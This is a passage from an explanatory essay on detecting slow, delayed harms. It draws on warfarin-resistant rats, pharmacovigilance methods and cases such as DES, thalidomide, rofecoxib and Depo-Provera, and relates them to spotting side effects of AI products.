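Many rats die before resistance becomes common. Suppose 10 rats in a population of 10,000 are resistant. Each poisoning kills 90% of the ordinary rats and none of the resistant ones, and the survivors then breed until the population is back to 10,000, with offspring that take after their parents. Resistant rats make up about 1% of the population after one poisoning, 9% after two and 50% after three. By then, about 26,000 rats have died.

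Resistance can also harm the rats that have it. *Warfarin resistance* (Greaves, Redfern and colleagues, 1977) describes a study of an area on the border of England and Wales, where resistant rats appeared on two farms in 1959 and spread across a circle about 53 km wide by 1966. Rats that inherit the altered gene from both parents need nearly 20 times as much vitamin K as ordinary rats, and can bleed without eating any poison. Rats with one copy need only two or three times as much. Single-copy rats therefore did best where farmers used warfarin, and the share of resistant rats stayed at around 44% for nine years. In two valleys where the researchers persuaded almost all the farmers to stop using anticoagulants, the share fell from 57% to 39% in two years.

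Poison makers responded with stronger anticoagulants. In 1977 Greaves and colleagues wrote that people generally believed these had solved the problem, but resistance to them appeared within a few years, according to a guideline by the British Rodenticide Resistance Action Group (RRAG, 2021). BPCA, a trade body for British pest controllers, reports that 77% of rats and 95% of mice sampled between 2009 and 2023 carried mutations that make anticoagulants less effective, though the samples may not represent the whole country. Resistance varies greatly between places and species. In *Distribution and frequency of Vkorc1 polymorphisms in house mice and Norway rats*, Yu, Toledo and colleagues (2026) found changes in the enzyme in 84% of house mice but only 2% of rats in the north-eastern United States. The effect of these changes in rats is unknown.

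A rat that survives one test for warfarin resistance is not necessarily resistant. In samples from two dozen American cities, between 1.6% and 76.2% of rats survived the standard test, but *Warfarin resistance revisited* reports that most of these survivors died when researchers gave them warfarin again.

### How far the comparison with people holds

The main weakness in comparing people to rats is that people have records, autopsies and statistics. Armour and Barnett examined the bodies of 42 rats from their field sites and found internal bleeding in every one. Rats can't perform autopsies or compare deaths at a poisoned farm with deaths at the farm next door. People should therefore be much better than rats at detecting a harm that is late but distinctive.

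They have less of an advantage when the harm looks like something that happens anyway. Bleeding throughout the body pointed to an anticoagulant, but no equivalent examination shows whether a chatbot made someone lonely.

The rat field tests are also informative only about delay. They offer almost no guide to diffuse harms, which slightly raise the rate of a common problem among millions of people. A poison that kills 70% of a population has a large and concentrated effect.

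A second difference is that rat poison has a designer. Manufacturers looked for compounds that rats would not avoid, and when the rats became resistant, they looked for stronger ones. Most harms from AI are side effects that nobody wants, so the success of slow poisons is no evidence that slow harms from AI are common. It is still evidence about what happens when a harm is slow, because a rat's ability to connect a meal with an illness does not depend on why the illness is late. Slow faults can also accumulate without a designer if developers keep repairing only the ones that appear quickly. But a side effect does not change to escape detection, so a method that finds it once should keep working as long as the product stays the same.

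Fatal poisoning is harder to learn from than most of the harms people worry about with AI. A rat that has eaten a fatal dose can't use what it learns and, as far as anyone knows, can't warn the others. Someone whose skills have faded or who has followed bad advice can usually still complain, change their habits or take part in a study, and relatives can speak for those who have died. This difference weakens the analogy for individual harms that people can recognise, but it matters less if the person never realises that anything has gone wrong.

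Resistance is not an acceptable model for protecting individual people, because it works by letting the vulnerable die. A milder form of selection could happen among organisations. If an AI tool slowly made firms worse at their work, firms that avoided it might outlast the others without anyone understanding why. But that would not help if the harm fell on customers or the public while the firm did well.

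The farmers in Greaves's study resemble human overseers more closely than the rats do. They could keep records and ask for expert help, and the slow harm they faced was the loss of a useful poison. Warfarin was easy and fairly safe to handle, so many kept using it until it visibly stopped working. By then, usually every rat left on the farm was resistant. Greaves and colleagues could track the spread of resistance because they trapped and tested rats on randomly chosen patches of land, whether or not the farmer had noticed a problem.

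## Case reports of drug harms that appeared late

A doctor or patient who suspects that a medicine has harmed someone can send a spontaneous report to the manufacturer or a national drug agency. Regulators have relied on these reports since the 1960s. Case reports have revealed harms that took many years to appear, but most of those harms were rare and easy to recognise.

### From a suspicion to a signal

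Before anyone files a report, somebody has to notice the illness, know that the patient took the drug, and think that the two might be connected, though they don't have to prove it. Sharrar and Dieck (2013), in *Monitoring product safety in the postmarketing environment*, emphasise that a report only establishes that the illness came after the drug. The cause may be the disease that the drug was treating or another medicine, or the timing may be a coincidence.

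In the United States, a drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has kept a database of reports since 1969. The World Health Organization's international database, VigiBase, started in 1968 and held more than 7 million reports by 2012.

Analysts search these databases for pairs of a drug and an illness that occur together more often than expected. They then read the individual reports, ask for missing details, and agree on a definition of the illness to avoid mixing different conditions. They also check whether the patients differ from the people who usually get the illness. Sharrar and Dieck describe reports of multiple sclerosis after hepatitis B vaccination. The patients had the same mix of ages and sexes as multiple sclerosis patients in general, which suggested coincidence, and later studies found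 no link. A suspected link that this kind of review doesn't rule out counts as a signal, and may lead to a formal study, a new warning on the label or the withdrawal of the drug.

### Comparing reports with other reports

A database of reports omits people who took a drug without problems and people who fell ill but told nobody, so analysts can't calculate a risk from it. Instead, they use disproportionality analysis, which compares the reports about one drug with the reports about all the others. If liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug, the possible link should be investigated.

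The reporting odds ratio is one common measure. Here is a made-up example:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 20 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 |

For the new drug, the odds that a report concerns liver failure are 20 ÷ 500, or 0.04. For all other drugs, they are 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.01. The reporting odds ratio is 0.04 ÷ 0.01, or 4.

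The 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved that figure:

e^(ln 4 ± 1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/500 + 1/1,000 + 1/100,000))

This gives a range of about 2.5 to 6.3. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smallest number in the table, the 20 reports. Analysts usually flag a pair if the bottom of the range is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so this one would qualify.

A ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. If a newspaper story about the drug prompts doctors to report 20 more cases that they would otherwise not have reported, the ratio doubles to 8, although the drug is no more dangerous. If the drug also causes headaches and patients file another 1,500 reports about those, the ratio for liver failure falls from 4 to 1, and the warning disappears. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous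 reporting systems*, a review by pharmacovigilance researchers, criticizes many published studies for presenting these ratios as if they measured risk.

### Thalidomide, a harm visible at birth

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. If a woman took it at a certain stage of early pregnancy, it could stop the baby's limbs from developing properly. Thousands of children were born with very short or missing arms and legs, a condition called phocomelia. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the manufacturer in November 1961, and it withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks. The next month, the Australian obstetrician William McBride asked in a letter to *The Lancet* whether other doctors had seen similar cases.

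The harm thalidomide caused was easier to report than most drug harms. The damage was obvious at birth, about eight months after the dose, when the mother could often still remember what she had taken. Phocomelia was also so rare that a doctor who saw two or three cases in a year had good reason to look for a cause. Even so, the drug was on sale for four years, and affected babies were born for months after its withdrawal because their mothers had already taken it.

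### DES, a harm that took a generation

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, was the first synthetic oestrogen. From the 1940s doctors prescribed it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), advertisements recommended it for all pregnancies. A randomised trial at the University of Chicago, reported in 1953, found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, but many doctors kept prescribing it. The trial could not have revealed the worst of the harm because the children were still infants.

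In 1966, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began to see vaginal cancer in teenagers and young women. The hospital had no earlier record of the disease in anyone under 50. Most of the patients had clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland-forming cells. When the doctors interviewed the patients' mothers, one said she had taken DES during pregnancy and wondered whether it was connected to the cancer.

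The daughters' doctors probably could not have thought of this unaided. They had not prescribed the drug, and their patients had been exposed to it only before birth. DES-type drugs also went by dozens of names. *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Sestili, 1977) lists them to help women find out what their mothers had been given.

#### Eight patients and 32 controls

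Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, tested the mother's idea with a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. They studied the seven Boston patients and one from elsewhere, all aged 15 to 22, and matched each with four healthy women born in the same hospital within five days of her. Then they asked all 40 mothers about their pregnancies, including drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages.

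Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES. None of the 32 other mothers had.

Their confidence was based on a probability calculation. In seven of the groups of five, exactly one mother had taken DES. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, there would be a one in five chance that she was the patient's mother. The chance that she was the patient's mother in all seven groups would be (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

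Doctors gave DES mainly to women who had bled or miscarried, so the troubled pregnancies themselves might have caused the cancer. Herbst and colleagues found that bleeding and earlier miscarriages were more common among the patients' mothers, but both were less strongly linked to the cancer than DES was. Some of the control mothers had bled or miscarried without taking DES, and their daughters were healthy. A second study confirmed the result the same year, and the FDA warned against giving DES to pregnant women.

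Eight cases were enough because the cancer was almost unknown at that age and nearly all the patients shared an exposure that was absent among the controls. The risk to any one daughter was small. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) put it at about 0.1%. The study followed more than 4,600 exposed daughters and found four cases, compared with the 0.1 cases expected from national rates. Starting from the patients was much quicker than following exposed babies, since a study that began following 1,000 of them in 1950 could have found one cancer or none after 20 years.

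The FDA's warning came too late for daughters who had already been exposed. According to UChicago Medicine, a registry of cases contained 91 by 1972, nearly 500 by 1981 and about 700 by 2014. The discovery still helped some of these women. The National Cancer Institute advised exposed daughters to have a gynaecological examination, and UChicago Medicine attributes the patients' 20-year survival rate of 69% to early diagnosis and aggressive surgery.

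#### The commoner harms

Once doctors knew that DES could harm daughters, researchers began to look for other effects. Hoover and colleagues combined three studies from the 1970s, one of which had traced the children of the women in the 1953 trial. They compared 4,653 exposed women with 1,927 unexposed women, looking at fertility and pregnancy problems up to age 45 and cancers up to age 55.

| Outcome | Exposed daughters | Unexposed daughters |
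|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Premature delivery, among women who gave birth | 53.3% | 17.8% |
| Breast cancer at 40 or older | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Clear-cell cancer of the vagina or cervix | 0.1% | No cases |

For every 1,000 exposed daughters, DES caused about one clear-cell cancer, and apparently about 17 breast cancers and 178 cases of infertility. Clear-cell cancer was by far the rarest of these harms, but it was the one that led to the discovery that the drug was dangerous. The breast cancer figure is the least certain, because the data are also compatible with almost no increase.

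In 1971 many of the daughters were too young to have tried for children, so doctors had little chance to notice the infertility. Case reports would probably never have revealed it, even later. About one in six unexposed women also had trouble conceiving, and a doctor treating an infertile woman of 30 had no particular reason to ask what her mother took in 1950. Without the cancers, people might have attributed more than 100,000 cases of infertility to bad luck.

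#### The exposed generation in middle age

In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) used cancer registries to study whether the risk from DES continued past youth. The registries cover about 91% of the American population but don't record who was exposed to DES. The researchers therefore compared the number of clear-cell cancers among all women born from 1947 to 1971, when doctors prescribed DES most, with the number expected from the rates among women born earlier.

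| Age | Cases observed | Cases expected | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 135 | 39 | 3.4 (0.9 to 28.5) |
| 45–49 | 186 | 58 | 3.2 (1.1 to 15.8) |
| 50–54 | 217 | 112 | 1.9 (1.0 to 4.5) |
| 55–59 | 154 | 161 | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.6) |
| 60–64 | 112 | 62 | 1.8 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| 65–69 | 64 | 45 | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.2) |

The rate was higher than expected in every age group except 55 to 59, but in four of the six groups the difference could be due to chance. White and colleagues conclude only that the results suggest a raised risk in later life.

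DES probably can't account for the whole difference. Between 2 and 4 million American women took it while pregnant, during years with nearly 100 million births, so perhaps 3% of the generation was exposed. To more than triple the rate for everyone aged 40 to 44, that 3% would need about 80 times the normal risk. A Dutch study that White and colleagues cite suggests a risk nearer 20 times normal, though it rests on just two cases. Some of the excess may come from chance or from other differences between the generations.

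The registries were useful partly because voluntary reporting had declined. White and colleagues note that doctors sent fewer cases to the specialist registry in Chicago after a medical privacy law took effect in 2003, when many of the daughters were reaching middle age.

### How well reporting performs

DES and thalidomide are famous because people eventually discovered their harms, so they are a poor guide to how often reporting works. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched for every prescription medicine that any country had withdrawn because of side effects, with nearly all the withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. For 71% of the 462 products, the best evidence behind the withdrawal was case reports. That proportion was 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% for those launched from 2000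 to 2008, although the later group contained only 26 drugs.

Among products launched after 1960, the first published report of the reaction came a median of four years after launch, and for 31% of products it took at least five years. The first withdrawal typically came three years after the first report. First reports have come sooner in recent decades, but the time from report to withdrawal has not consistently shortened.

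A first report could take five years because the harm developed slowly, because few people used the drug at first, or because doctors saw cases and didn't suspect the drug, so the five-year figure doesn't measure latency alone. The study also includes only drugs whose harms somebody noticed. A drug that slightly raised the rate of heart attacks for 40 years without anyone noticing would be left out, so the figures make reporting look better than it is.

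#### Looking for what is already known

Doctors find it easier to report a reaction they have read about. Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, followed six drugs in the FDA's database. Three had labels that warned of the reaction from the start, and a statistical signal appeared within 2 to 10 months of launch. For the other three, whose labels didn't mention the reaction, the signal took 18 to 44 months to appear.

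Official warnings also made reporting faster. The median time from injury to report was 328 days before the FDA warned that the antibiotic telithromycin could cause severe liver injury, and 16 days afterwards. The study by Hashiguchi and colleagues is more an illustration than a measurement, because it covers only six drugs, which the researchers picked arbitrarily. They also left out reactions that develop slowly, such as cancer, and it seems likely that unexpected reactions of that kind take even longer to be reported.

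#### Cases that nobody reports

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. At that rate, eight cases of an illness would produce about half a report on average. Sharrar and Dieck think doctors are more likely to report serious reactions, especially ones they can't explain. Onakpoya and colleagues say doctors' reasons for not reporting include lack of time, forgetfulness and uncertainty about the cause.

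Even very heavy under-reporting can leave the reporting odds ratio nearly unchanged if it affects every kind of report equally. If 94% of each kind is missing, all four numbers in the table shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays about the same, though the range around it widens. Uneven under-reporting distorts the ratio more. In the liver failure example, suppose the failure appears years after treatment and doctors therefore report it only a quarter as often as they otherwise would. The 20 reports become 5, and the ratio falls from 4 to 1.

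#### Using the timing of a reaction

Timing might help separate real reactions from coincidences. If a drug causes a rash, the rash should appear at a typical time after the first dose, whereas coincidental rashes should appear at any time. Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2019), in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, tested this idea in the Dutch reporting database. An earlier trial of the method had worked badly, possibly because most reactions in the database began within a day or two, so their timing varied little. This time they included only the 3,247 drug-reaction pairs with a median delay of at least a week.

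For each drug and reaction, they checked whether the reaction's timing differed from its timing with other drugs. They then counted how many of the reactions listed in the drugs' official product information this method would have found. It found 8% to 34% of them, depending on how many reports and how long a delay they required, while the reporting odds ratio found 60% to 87%. The timing method's flags were nearly always correct, but most of the reactions it found would have been found without it.

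The odds ratio did better as the delay grew, but the longest category began at a median delay of 60 days, a small fraction of the delay with DES. The test also used reactions that regulators already knew about, some of which may have reached the product information because a high odds ratio had drawn attention to them. The test therefore can't show how well either method would find a late reaction that nobody suspects.

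Scholl and colleagues suggest another reason why most reactions in the database are quick. The longer the delay, the less likely people are to connect their symptoms with the drug and report them. This would make drug reactions in the database look faster than they really are.

### Stopping the drug and starting it again

Doctors who suspect a drug is harming a patient can often do a simple test called dechallenge, in which they stop the drug and see whether the patient recovers. If the patient does, they can give the drug again and see whether the symptoms return, which is called rechallenge. Sharrar and Dieck list a positive rechallenge among the factors that make an individual report more convincing.

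A reaction that returns when a patient restarts a drug is convincing evidence because the patient serves as their own comparison. Suppose somebody gets a rash on one day in 50 for no particular reason. The chance of a rash is then 1 in 50 on the first day of treatment and 1 in 50 on the day they restart, so both would happen by coincidence only once in 2,500 times. Doctors rarely restart a drug on purpose after a dangerous reaction, but patients sometimes do it by accident.

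Neither test works on a harm that is late and permanent. Stopping thalidomide could not restore a child's missing arm. The daughters' exposure to DES had ended before they were born, so there was nothing to stop. A rechallenge would take another 15 to 22 years to give a result, even if anyone were willing to attempt it. Doctors may also wrongly clear a drug because the patient stayed ill after stopping it, when the damage was already done.

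People can run the same tests on AI products, because stopping is easy and usually safe. Someone who suspects that late-night conversations with a chatbot are ruining their sleep can stop for two weeks and see whether they sleep better. But the test can mislead when the suspected harm is a loss of skill. A professional who has relied on an AI tool for years performs worse as soon as they stop using it, which makes the tool look helpful. It may have been both helping them and eroding their skill, and a week without it can't separate the two effects.

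### Which late harms reports can reveal

Experts appear to disagree about whether spontaneous reporting is useful for detecting late effects. Sharrar and Dieck write that spontaneous reporting systems are poor at detecting reactions with a long latency, because neither patients nor doctors think of a drug taken years before. They write that the systems are similarly poor at detecting when a drug causes an illness that is common anyway, such as a heart attack. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, however, lists late-onset reactions among those that disproportionality analysis is good at detecting, provided that they are rare and unexpected.

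The two views are compatible if the distinctiveness of the illness matters most. A strange enough illness makes people search for a cause, however long ago the exposure was, and DES was identified despite a delay of 20 years. But investigators still need a way to learn about the exposure. The Boston doctors could interview the mothers. If the mothers had died or forgotten the name of the drug, the eight cases might have remained unexplained.

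A small rise in a common illness is harder to detect, even with many reports. Suppose that for most drugs there is one report of a heart attack for every ten reports of other things, and that a new drug raises the risk of a heart attack by 5%. If the new drug has 1,000 other reports, it should have about 105 heart attack reports instead of 100. The reporting odds ratio is 1.05, with a range of roughly 0.86 to 1.29. Because that range includes 1, the drug would not be flagged. It would take about 21 times as many reports on the drug for the bottom of the range to rise above 1.

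By then the result would mean very little. A harmless drug would produce the same ratio if doctors were 5% more willing to report heart attacks with it than with other drugs, and reporting habits vary by far more than that. In practice, the reports would probably understate the risk, because a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack seldom suspects a tablet, so the extra cases would never reach the database. Finding them requires records of everyone who took the drug, including those whose doctors suspected nothing. The painkiller rofecoxib did raise the risk of heart attacks, and according to research cited in the same review, a search of linked health records could have revealed this about four years before spontaneous reports did.

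## Long-term studies that found late drug harms

Merck began selling rofecoxib, a drug prescribed mainly for arthritis, as Vioxx in May 1999. It withdrew the drug in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Both are common even among people who don't take the drug, so detecting the added risk required comparing people who took rofecoxib with people who did not.

### A trial of something else

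Merck hoped that rofecoxib would also prevent bowel polyps, and paid for a three-year trial to find out. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) describe the trial in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. They randomly assigned 2,586 patients in 29 countries to rofecoxib or a placebo. Committees that did not know which patients were taking rofecoxib decided whether each suspected heart attack, stroke or other clot met a definition written in advance. An outside board reviewed the safety data during the trial.

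| Period | Events on rofecoxib (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 18 months | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| After 18 months | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

A patient-year is one patient followed for one year, so rofecoxib caused about one extra event for every 140 people who took it for a year. The trial stopped two months early on the board's advice, and Merck withdrew the drug.

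The table is only weak evidence that rofecoxib was safe for the first 18 months. Bresalier and colleagues chose to divide the results at 18 months after seeing them. Most of the contrast between the two periods comes from the placebo group, whose rate fell by two thirds, while the rate on rofecoxib rose by less than a third. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included follow-up after treatment had stopped. It reported 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, and found that the relative risk did not change much over time. The harm may therefore have started early and taken five years to find.

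Earlier trials had missed the risk. A pooled analysis of 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients found no significant increase in risk compared with a placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. But patients were followed for only about half a year on average, and some were taking older painkillers, which may carry a similar risk and so make a poor comparison.

In 2000 the VIGOR trial found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that rofecoxib was dangerous or that naproxen protected the heart. Merck favoured the second explanation.

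The polyp trial could establish the harm with so few patients because rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk. If the drug had raised the risk by only 10%, a trial would have needed about 60 times as many patients, or roughly 160,000, for equally strong evidence.

### The same harm in medical records

Medical records include heart attacks whether or not anyone blames a drug for them. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the records of 30 million Europeans for the period when rofecoxib was on sale. A strong link between rofecoxib and heart attacks appeared in the third quarter of 2000. In VigiBase, the international database of spontaneous reports, the link did not cross the usual threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was withdrawn. About 93% of the heart attacks reported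 there had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the danger was public.

The four-year gap probably overstates the records' advantage. The search of the records did not correct for differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who did not, and the estimated risk fell from 4.5 times normal in 2000 to about twice normal later. Patadia and colleagues add that records can take six months to a year to reach researchers. The search terms they list for VigiBase also omit the plain term "myocardial infarction", so that search may have missed some earlier reports.

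In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tried two better-controlled methods on British records. One compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped, and the link became clear with three years of data. The other compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with their use in earlier months. It estimated an 83% higher risk and showed the link with only two years of data.

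The second method cancels out anything about a patient that stays the same, such as genes or a long smoking habit. But it can exaggerate the risk of a new drug, because when a drug is becoming more popular, a patient is more likely to be taking it this month than a year ago, even if the drug is harmless.

Both studies looked for a harm that was already known. David Graham, an FDA drug safety official, spent nearly three years looking for it while the drug was on sale. His team used the records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, including 26,748 who had taken rofecoxib, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he told the US Senate that high doses multiplied the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death by 3.7, and low doses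 by 1.5, compared with a rival painkiller. He finished the main analysis in August 2004, weeks before the drug was withdrawn.

### Sentinel and its gaps

Partly because of the rofecoxib case, the United States built a standing system for such searches, called Sentinel. The FDA began setting it up in 2007, and by 2016 it covered 178 million health plan members. Insurers keep their own data, which link each person's prescriptions to later diagnoses. The FDA sends every insurer the same query, and the insurers return totals without names.

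Sentinel mostly tests suspicions that began elsewhere. *Interplay of Spontaneous Reporting and Longitudinal Healthcare Databases for Signal Management* (Crisafulli, Bate and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples involving drugs that prevent blood clots. Doctors reported unexpectedly many bleeds in patients taking one of them, dabigatran, but Sentinel found no more bleeding than with the older drug warfarin. Reports also linked this class of drugs to inflamed blood vessels in the skin, but Sentinel found no increase. A third study, of more than a million new users, found that women taking rivaroxaban were 19% to 34% more likely to need surgery for severe uterine bleeding than women taking similar drugs. That result contributed to new label warnings for the whole class.

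Crisafulli and colleagues argue for using reports and records together. Reports arrive within days, cover herbal and over-the-counter products, and often describe the illness in detail. Records arrive months late but include people who took the drug and stayed well. Analysts can take the number of cases from reports and the background rate from records, then check whether there are more cases than expected by chance. They can also use the reported delays between dose and illness to decide how long after a dose to search the records.

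Searching records without a prior suspicion is harder. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, note that 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions make 225 million pairs. Even if only one harmless pair in 100,000 were flagged, investigators would have more than 2,000 false leads to check. Coste, Wong and colleagues, in *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, reviewed 101 articles on such searches and found no method that was consistently best. Regulators do not yet search this way routinely, so evidence of an unsuspected harm could go unnoticed in the records for years.

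American records are also poorly suited to finding slow harms because people change insurers when they change jobs, and their new insurer usually can't see the old records. If a quarter of members leave each year, 24% of the original group remain after five years and 6% after ten. Researchers comparing outcomes at ten years would then have to start with about 18 times as many people as they needed at the end.

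Earlier changes of insurer can also hide a harm among people who stay with their current one. A woman who took a drug at 20 and fell ill at 35 may appear in her current insurer's records as someone who never took it. Her illness then counts towards the background rate and makes the drug look safer. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, has less of this problem because people usually stay in it for life. So do France and the Scandinavian countries, where records cover nearly everyone.

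### A contraceptive injection and a slow-growing tumour

French records helped to reveal a much slower harm from medroxyprogesterone, a hormone injected every three months to prevent pregnancy and best known as Depo-Provera. The FDA approved it as a contraceptive in 1992, and millions of women have used it. It is now linked to meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Most meningiomas are benign and grow slowly, but they can cause seizures and may need surgery.

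The evidence began with case reports about a related hormone, cyproterone. *Medroxyprogesterone acetate and meningioma* recounts that doctors in Italy and France described the first cases in 2007, and that the French patient's tumour stopped growing after she stopped taking the drug. In 2019, a study by the French national health insurer found the risk of meningioma was 20 times normal after about five years of use. The European Medicines Agency then restricted cyproterone and recommended regular brain scans for people taking it.

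That gave researchers a reason to check similar hormones. In March 2024 Roland and colleagues published *Use of progestogens and the risk of intracranial meningioma*, which compared 18,061 French women who had surgery for a meningioma with 90,305 women who had not. Nine of the first group and 11 of the second had used the injection. Users had an estimated 5.6 times the odds of needing surgery, with a range from 2.3 to 13.6. The range is wide because so few of the women had used the injection.

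The earlier result rests on nine patients, so it needs checking elsewhere. In American data, Griffin (2024), *The Association between Medroxyprogesterone Acetate Exposure and Meningioma*, found a link that was stronger with longer use. *Hormonal contraceptives and the risk of meningioma*, which used Swedish registers, also found five times the odds of meningioma. Women who choose the injection may differ from other women in ways the records omit, but the same difference is unlikely to explain the results in all three countries.

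The Swedish figures amount to two extra tumours a year for every 10,000 women exposed. A doctor with 100 patients on the injection would expect to see one extra case every 50 years. Meningioma is the most common tumour that starts in the adult brain or nervous system, so a single case would not look strange.

The European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended a warning for high-dose products, including the injection, in September 2024. The FDA approved a warning for the American label in December 2025, 33 years after it approved the contraceptive.

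### Fifteen years of follow-up for gene therapies

For gene therapies, regulators set the length of follow-up before they knew what they would find. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys born without a working immune system. They used a virus to insert a missing gene into the boys' blood-forming cells. Five developed leukaemia two to six years later, because the virus had inserted the gene next to genes that control cell growth.

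The FDA now advises developers to follow patients for up to 15 years after any treatment that permanently inserts genes into their DNA. Doctors should examine them every year for five years, and the study team should contact them at least yearly for ten more.

CAR-T therapy is the most widely used treatment of this kind. Doctors remove some of a cancer patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, add a gene that makes them attack the cancer, and return them to the patient. The FDA approved the first product in August 2017 and required its maker to run a 15-year study. In January 2024 two FDA officials, Verdun and Marks, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 22 patients had developed new T-cell cancers. American hospitals had given more than 27,000 doses, or about 8 known cases per 10,000 doses. All 14 cases with enough detail had appeared within two years of treatment.

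In three cases, tests found the inserted gene in the cancer cells. This evidence links a particular patient's illness to the treatment without a comparison group, which is rare in drug safety. It does not prove that the inserted gene started the cancer, since a T cell carrying the gene could have turned cancerous for another reason. Most of these patients had also had chemotherapy, which can cause second cancers.

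The FDA put its most prominent warning on all CAR-T products in 2024, but it still considers that their benefits outweigh the risks. In June 2025 it dropped a safety programme that had limited them to certified hospitals. It kept the 15-year studies, and the first patients to receive an approved product will not reach 15 years until 2032.

Skysona, another gene therapy, treats a rare brain disease in boys. By 2024, seven of the 67 boys in its trials had developed a blood cancer. Doctors diagnosed one of them more than seven years after treatment, so a five-year study would have missed his cancer.

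### Early measurements in place of late outcomes

*Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trial design, describes how the time and expense of long trials create pressure to use surrogate outcomes. A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome they think it predicts. For example, they might measure blood pressure for three months instead of counting strokes for five years.

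It isn't enough for the surrogate to predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate. If a drug lowers blood pressure but also damages the heart in some other way, two patients with the same blood pressure will face different risks if only one took the drug, so blood pressure is not a valid surrogate.

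Rofecoxib, for example, raised patients' blood pressure by a few points within four weeks, which could have served as an early warning. But when Bresalier and colleagues adjusted for blood pressure, the relative risk of heart attacks and strokes fell only from 1.92 to 1.87. It would have fallen to about 1 if the rise in blood pressure explained all the extra cases. Clinic readings are imprecise, so blood pressure may have contributed somewhat more than this adjustment suggests, but anyone relying on it to estimate the risk would have missed most of the danger.

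#### The CAST trial

A surrogate can even improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether the drugs saved lives. Investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats fell sharply, then randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or take a placebo.

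Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate in patients chosen because the surrogate, their count of extra beats, had improved. Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also caused fatal heart rhythm disturbances that the count did not capture.

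Waiting for the real outcome took less than a year on average, so the surrogate saved little time. For harms that take ten years to appear, a surrogate would save much more time but would also be much harder to check. Testing Prentice's criterion requires a study that measures both the surrogate and the final outcome, so somebody has to wait the ten years at least once. Even then, a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that causes damage through a different mechanism.

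### What it took to find these harms

The successful studies depended on four things.

1. A record of who was exposed, made at the time. The French researchers did not have to ask women which injections they had received years earlier, because the insurer had paid for them. Records of this kind still have holes. Suling and Pigeot note that insurance data usually leave out smoking, drinking and weight, and do not show whether patients took the pills they collected.
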